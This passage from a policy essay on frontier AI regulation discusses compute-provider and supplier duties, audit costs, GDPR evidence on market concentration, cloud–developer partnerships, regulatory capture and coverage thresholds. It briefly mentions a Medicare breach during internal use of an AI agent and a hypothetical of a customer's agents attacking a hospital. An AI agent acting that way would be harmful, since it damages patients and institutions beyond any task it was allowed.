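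### Compute providers and data suppliers in these rules

Almost all of these duties fall on developers. The main exception was SB 1047's duty on cluster operators, but that bill was vetoed and SB 53 has no equivalent. The July version of FRONTIER also puts its reporting, audit and verification duties on developers.

The White House accord is only an apparent exception. Nvidia signed it, but the commitments concern the safety of models, which Nvidia trains as well as designing chips. Nvidia could keep every promise without checking who buys its chips, which was the issue in the Megaspeed affair. Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest cloud businesses, did not sign. Google signed, but the published commitments do not include examining the customers who rent its machines.

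It is reasonable not to make compute providers judge models, because they cannot see what they would have to judge. It is harder to understand why lawmakers don't use the information providers do have. SB 53 and the July version of FRONTIER both apply only above 10^26 operations, and both leave developers to work out whether they have crossed that threshold. A cloud company could confirm the approximate figure from its billing records. This small duty would give officials a way to find developers that had never registered.

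Data suppliers are in much the same position. The EU and California make developers publish summaries of their training data, but the people who collected or labelled the data don't have to publish one. The AI Act does require companies that supply components or services for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on what information they will share. In the hospital case, though, the records went to the start-up, which used them for a general-purpose model long before anyone built a scheduling agent. So the supplier probably would not have had to tell the software firm anything, including that nobody had checked how the clinics used their codes.

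## What such duties do to competition

A duty to certify could harm competition in three ways. Its costs may burden small companies most, a company with the power to certify or refuse others may use that power against rivals, and large companies may shape the standards to suit themselves. Most of the rules proposed so far require less of smaller developers, because lawmakers worry that only the largest companies could otherwise afford to comply. But these problems need different remedies. Exempting small developers from audits, for example, would not stop a cloud company from delaying a rival's training run.

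### The cost of an audit

Suppose that every developer must pay for an annual audit costing $5 million, and that each company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit.

| Annual revenue | Audit as a share of revenue | Audit as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| $500 million | 1% | 10% |
| $50 million | 10% | 100% |

The audit's cost would be minor for the largest company but would wipe out the smallest company's profit. That company might raise its prices, look for an investor or stop developing models. Some people thinking of starting a company would make the same calculation and give up the idea without anyone noticing.

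How much this matters depends on what the company is building. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs nearly $140 million, so the audit would add less than 4% to the cost of a frontier model, which the developer could probably afford. The software firm in the hospital case only fine-tuned someone else's published model, so the audit would cost it far more than the training.

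Auditors might charge a small company less, since it has fewer models and fewer staff to examine. But the price is unlikely to fall in proportion to revenue, because testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon takes roughly the same work whoever trained it.

### Websites and apps after the GDPR

AI safety laws are too new to show how such costs affect a market. Some of the best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that took effect on 25 May 2018. Companies that break it can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide revenue.

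In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside suppliers that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or show videos. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing to be a visitor from France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

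Large suppliers lost less business than small ones. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage market share and adding the squares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. This index rose 17%, from 146 to 171, and in advertising it rose 25%. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of the two, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration rose whether or not sites asked visitors for consent, so the sites' own choices probably caused the increase. Sites may have thought that large suppliers offered better products or carried less legal risk.

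By the end of 2018, overall supplier numbers and concentration had returned to their original levels. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about fines. Advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. The later figures are less reliable than those for the first week, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and the study had no clean group of unaffected sites for comparison.

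The effect on phone apps seems to have been larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. Of 650 German developers who answered a survey, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

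Most of the apps that disappeared probably had few users. The missing new apps matter more, because developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed. If one new app in 100 becomes popular and nobody knows which, cutting launches from 200,000 to 100,000 a quarter means 1,000 fewer popular apps each quarter. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 installations fell almost as sharply as the number of launches. They estimate that in the long run the law reduced the value of apps to consumers by 32%. The estimate comes from an economic model and leaves out any benefit from better privacy. The law also affected apps worldwide, so it is hard to know what would have happened without it.

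These results are a poor guide to frontier developers, which are few and can raise billions of dollars. They are more relevant to the thousands of firms that fine-tune models or build agents. If each of those firms needed an expensive certificate, many products would probably never appear, including some useful ones as well as the dangerous ones the rule is meant to keep off the market.

The study of websites also suggests that customers might favour large AI suppliers. A hospital that may have to answer for its supplier's mistakes has a reason to choose a famous company with a large legal department, even if a small firm's agent is safer. The small firm might win some of these customers if it could buy a credible safety certificate at a reasonable price. Small advertising companies did not have that option in 2018, because no certificate of GDPR compliance was widely recognised.

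### Cloud companies with a stake in developers

An AI developer that gets its safety certificate from a competitor gives up more than the fee. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examined the three largest such partnerships. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. All three investors also develop their own AI models.

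The terms varied, but the investors received large ownership stakes, a share of revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exclusive treatment. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services, but they received discounted computing, which other developers might not get.

The partnerships gave the cloud companies a lot of private information too. At least one saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. An internal document described such partnerships as a bridge until the company's own model was competitive.

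The report does not find that anyone broke the law, and it does not measure the effect on competition. According to the report, cloud companies might have a reason to limit computing for developers other than their partners. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further in the agency's press release, saying that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

A duty to certify customers' models would increase this power. Suppose a cloud company had to approve each large training run, including those of a developer that competed with the company's AI partner. The developer would have to hand over its test results, its training plans and perhaps its release date. The cloud company could then spend three months asking for more evidence, and outsiders would find it hard to tell caution from sabotage. At METR's current doubling rate, the time horizon of the best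 models would grow by almost 80% during the delay. The cloud company might also approve its partner's runs too easily.

A developer refused by one cloud provider may also find it hard to switch to another. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Microsoft and Amazon each supplied 30% to 40% of basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area in 2024. Google, in third place, supplied 5% to 10%. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year, partly because providers charge for moving data out and their systems differ.

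These figures cover ordinary computing for all kinds of business, so they may overstate how tied a frontier developer is to one cloud provider. The CMA found that large customers were more likely to use several providers, and that AI had not yet materially changed competition in cloud services. It recommended considering Microsoft and Amazon for "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose rules on their conduct.

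In October 2026 the authority proposed giving Microsoft this status too, though for its business software (CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026)). Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, reports that the authority was also looking at how Microsoft bundles its products and at rivals to Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. An assistant for office work is much more useful if it can read a company's documents and email. If Microsoft had to certify which assistants were safe enough to connect to its software, it would be judging Copilot's competitors.

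The ties between cloud companies and developers have changed since the American report. Cen and colleagues quote an April 2026 account that describes Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as no longer exclusive, though Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI also offers its models through Google's cloud. This gives developers more alternatives. But Cen and colleagues find that ties across the industry have tended to become more concentrated since the end of 2023, even as the number of companies has grown.

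Heim and colleagues, who proposed using compute providers as intermediaries for regulators, think narrowly targeted duties should have a limited effect on competition. Their argument is convincing on costs. If the duties apply only to the largest training runs, neither a small cloud company that rents out 50 chips at a time nor its customers would have to do anything. The argument is weaker on the power to refuse, because the few developers affected are the ones that compete most directly with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

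### Separating the certifier from the supplier

The obvious remedy is to leave the judgment to someone who does not sell competing models. The cloud company would then only pass on facts it can confirm, and would refuse a customer only if the customer lacked a required document or the regulator ordered the refusal.

A cloud company would still have some discretion. It might reject documents from a rival that it would accept from its partner, or take weeks to check them. Fixed deadlines and a right of appeal would help, though a developer that depends on the cloud company may be reluctant to complain. The cloud company might also use what it learns from the checks in its own products. A law could forbid the staff who do the checks from sharing information with the teams that build models, but someone would have to enforce this, and some partnerships let the cloud company and the developer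 place engineers in each other's teams.

Separation also slows the response to an emergency. If a cloud company saw a customer's agents attacking a hospital, it should not have to wait for an official. It could be allowed to suspend the account at once, provided it told the regulator immediately and restored service within a day or two unless the regulator agreed with the suspension.

### Regulatory capture

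A certifier with no products to sell can still apply standards that the largest companies wrote. Economists say an industry has "captured" its regulator when the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, applies this argument to a proposal for licensing frontier models. He notes that many of the people who wrote the proposal had connections to OpenAI and Google. Under a licensing system, a new company would need permission before building a model as good as the best existing ones. The licensing board would decide who could have the most powerful technology in the world, so companies would have a strong reason to try to control the board.

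Howard also thinks licensing cannot make a general-purpose model safe, because people can use it for almost anything. The most developers could do is restrict the public to a limited service while keeping the full model for themselves. As models help build better models, the companies with full access would move further ahead. Howard would instead regulate risky uses and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

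The Medicare breach, which happened while OpenAI was using its agent internally, weakens Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But the worry about who controls the licensing board does not depend on that claim, and it applies equally to a body that issues safety certificates.

Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak. For a 2024 study, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who were mainly worried that the industry's influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. Experts mentioned the industry's ability to set the agenda in 15 of the interviews. These opinions don't measure how much influence companies have, but they suggest that looking only for rules that shut out competitors would miss much of the problem.

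The record of the large companies suggests that safety rules do not mainly protect them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic gave it only cautious support after lawmakers had weakened it. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and xAI sued to block California's law on training data.

This does not prove that the rules would have left competition unharmed. A large company might prefer no rules but, if it must have some, prefer those it already follows. A company the size of Google can easily provide the monitoring team, auditor and independent board members that the White House accord calls for. A ten-person start-up may have no independent board members, and appointing one would do little to make its model safer. If Congress turned the accord into a law for every developer, that law would exclude small companies, even if nobody intended it to.

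### The open-weights letter

The charge that safety rules protect incumbents came up again in 2026 during a debate over open-weight models. According to *Responsibility follows control*, more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights after Axios reported that US officials had considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

Some critics accused Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its leading models private, of wanting a ban on open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests.

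A rule that treats open and closed models equally would still be harder on open ones, because a careful tester would demand more evidence about a model that nobody can withdraw once it is released. This would help Anthropic in the market, but the extra burden would be justified whether or not Anthropic benefited.

Both sides have money at stake. A developer that sells access to its model loses customers when others give away something similar, while a company that builds on free models would have to pay more without them. Asking what a particular test would detect is therefore more useful than asking who supports it. A test that reliably identifies models that could help someone make a biological weapon is worth having even if it benefits a large company. If a test mainly checks whether a developer has the right committees, Buytaert seems right to worry that a rule could protect the largest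 developers without making anyone safer.

### Thresholds

Most proposals include a threshold, based on computing, revenue or research spending, that is meant to protect small companies. The table applies one example of each kind of threshold to four fictional companies.

| Company | Training above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | AI research above $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
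| Established frontier developer | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Supermarket chain with a small model for ordering stock | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Ten-person firm with a model that can help design pathogens | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Revenue is a good guide to whether a company can afford an audit, but not to whether it needs one, so laws such as SB 53 combine it with a computing threshold. This exempts companies such as supermarkets, which have high revenue but don't train large models. However, a new laboratory that passes the computing threshold is still exempt from the heavier duties until its revenue is high enough.

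In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation should target companies instead of models. Their illustrative threshold would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States in 2025.

They think the amount of computing used to train a model is becoming a worse guide to what it can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024 that worked through problems before answering, was almost certainly below SB 1047's computing threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding. The amount is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing another model used to generate the training data, and developers near the threshold would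 argue for whichever answer kept them below it.

Applying the duties to companies rather than models avoids most of these disputes. Officials can track research budgets more easily than training methods, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. The duties could also cover matters that no test of a model would reveal, such as whether a developer vets its staff or protects its research from spies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a high threshold to reduce the pressure towards market concentration and let the few available officials focus on the companies that matter most.

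A company could try to escape these duties by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Proponents reply that banking and employment law already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one. With so few companies near the frontier, such a split would also be easy to notice.

The ten-person firm is a more serious problem for rules that single out the largest developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and admit that they "do not have any very good answer". They would still regulate the largest developers separately, because the newest dangers will probably appear there, and would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

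The duties could instead apply to any model with dangerous capabilities, whoever made it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this, like liability, would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities. Requiring everyone who releases a general-purpose model to run the same short test would help, but the test would need to be cheap for small companies.

### Public testing and shared audits

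A public body could write such a test and run it for a small fee. If screening for a few catastrophic capabilities cost $20,000, a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 0.04% of that revenue on it, slightly less than the 0.05% that the company with $10 billion in revenue would spend on the $5 million audit. Only developers whose models failed the screening would need the full audit.

The public body might have too few experts, which could create a queue. A three-month wait would hurt a start-up that is running out of money more than it would hurt Google. A short screening would also miss some dangerous models, and developers might learn how to pass it. The body could keep some of its questions secret and change them regularly, but a small company would then find it harder to understand why it had failed.

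Firms could also share the cost of a full audit. If 500 firms built products on the same open-weight model, a $5 million audit of that model would cost them $10,000 each. Each firm would have a reason to wait for the others to pay, so a regulator might have to collect the money from everyone who used the model commercially. If the auditors missed a fault, all 500 products would have it.

A shared audit would not cover what each firm did to the model afterwards, but the software firm in the hospital case could concentrate on testing its own changes instead of paying to investigate training it had not done.

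Even with cheap tests, a regulator would have to find the ten-person firm. Sites that distribute open-weight models could ask for a test result before listing a new model, which would catch careless developers but not those who shared files privately. If the firm came forward and its model failed the test, it could not afford the full audit. The government could then pay for the audit, on condition that the firm kept the weights private until the audit was finished.
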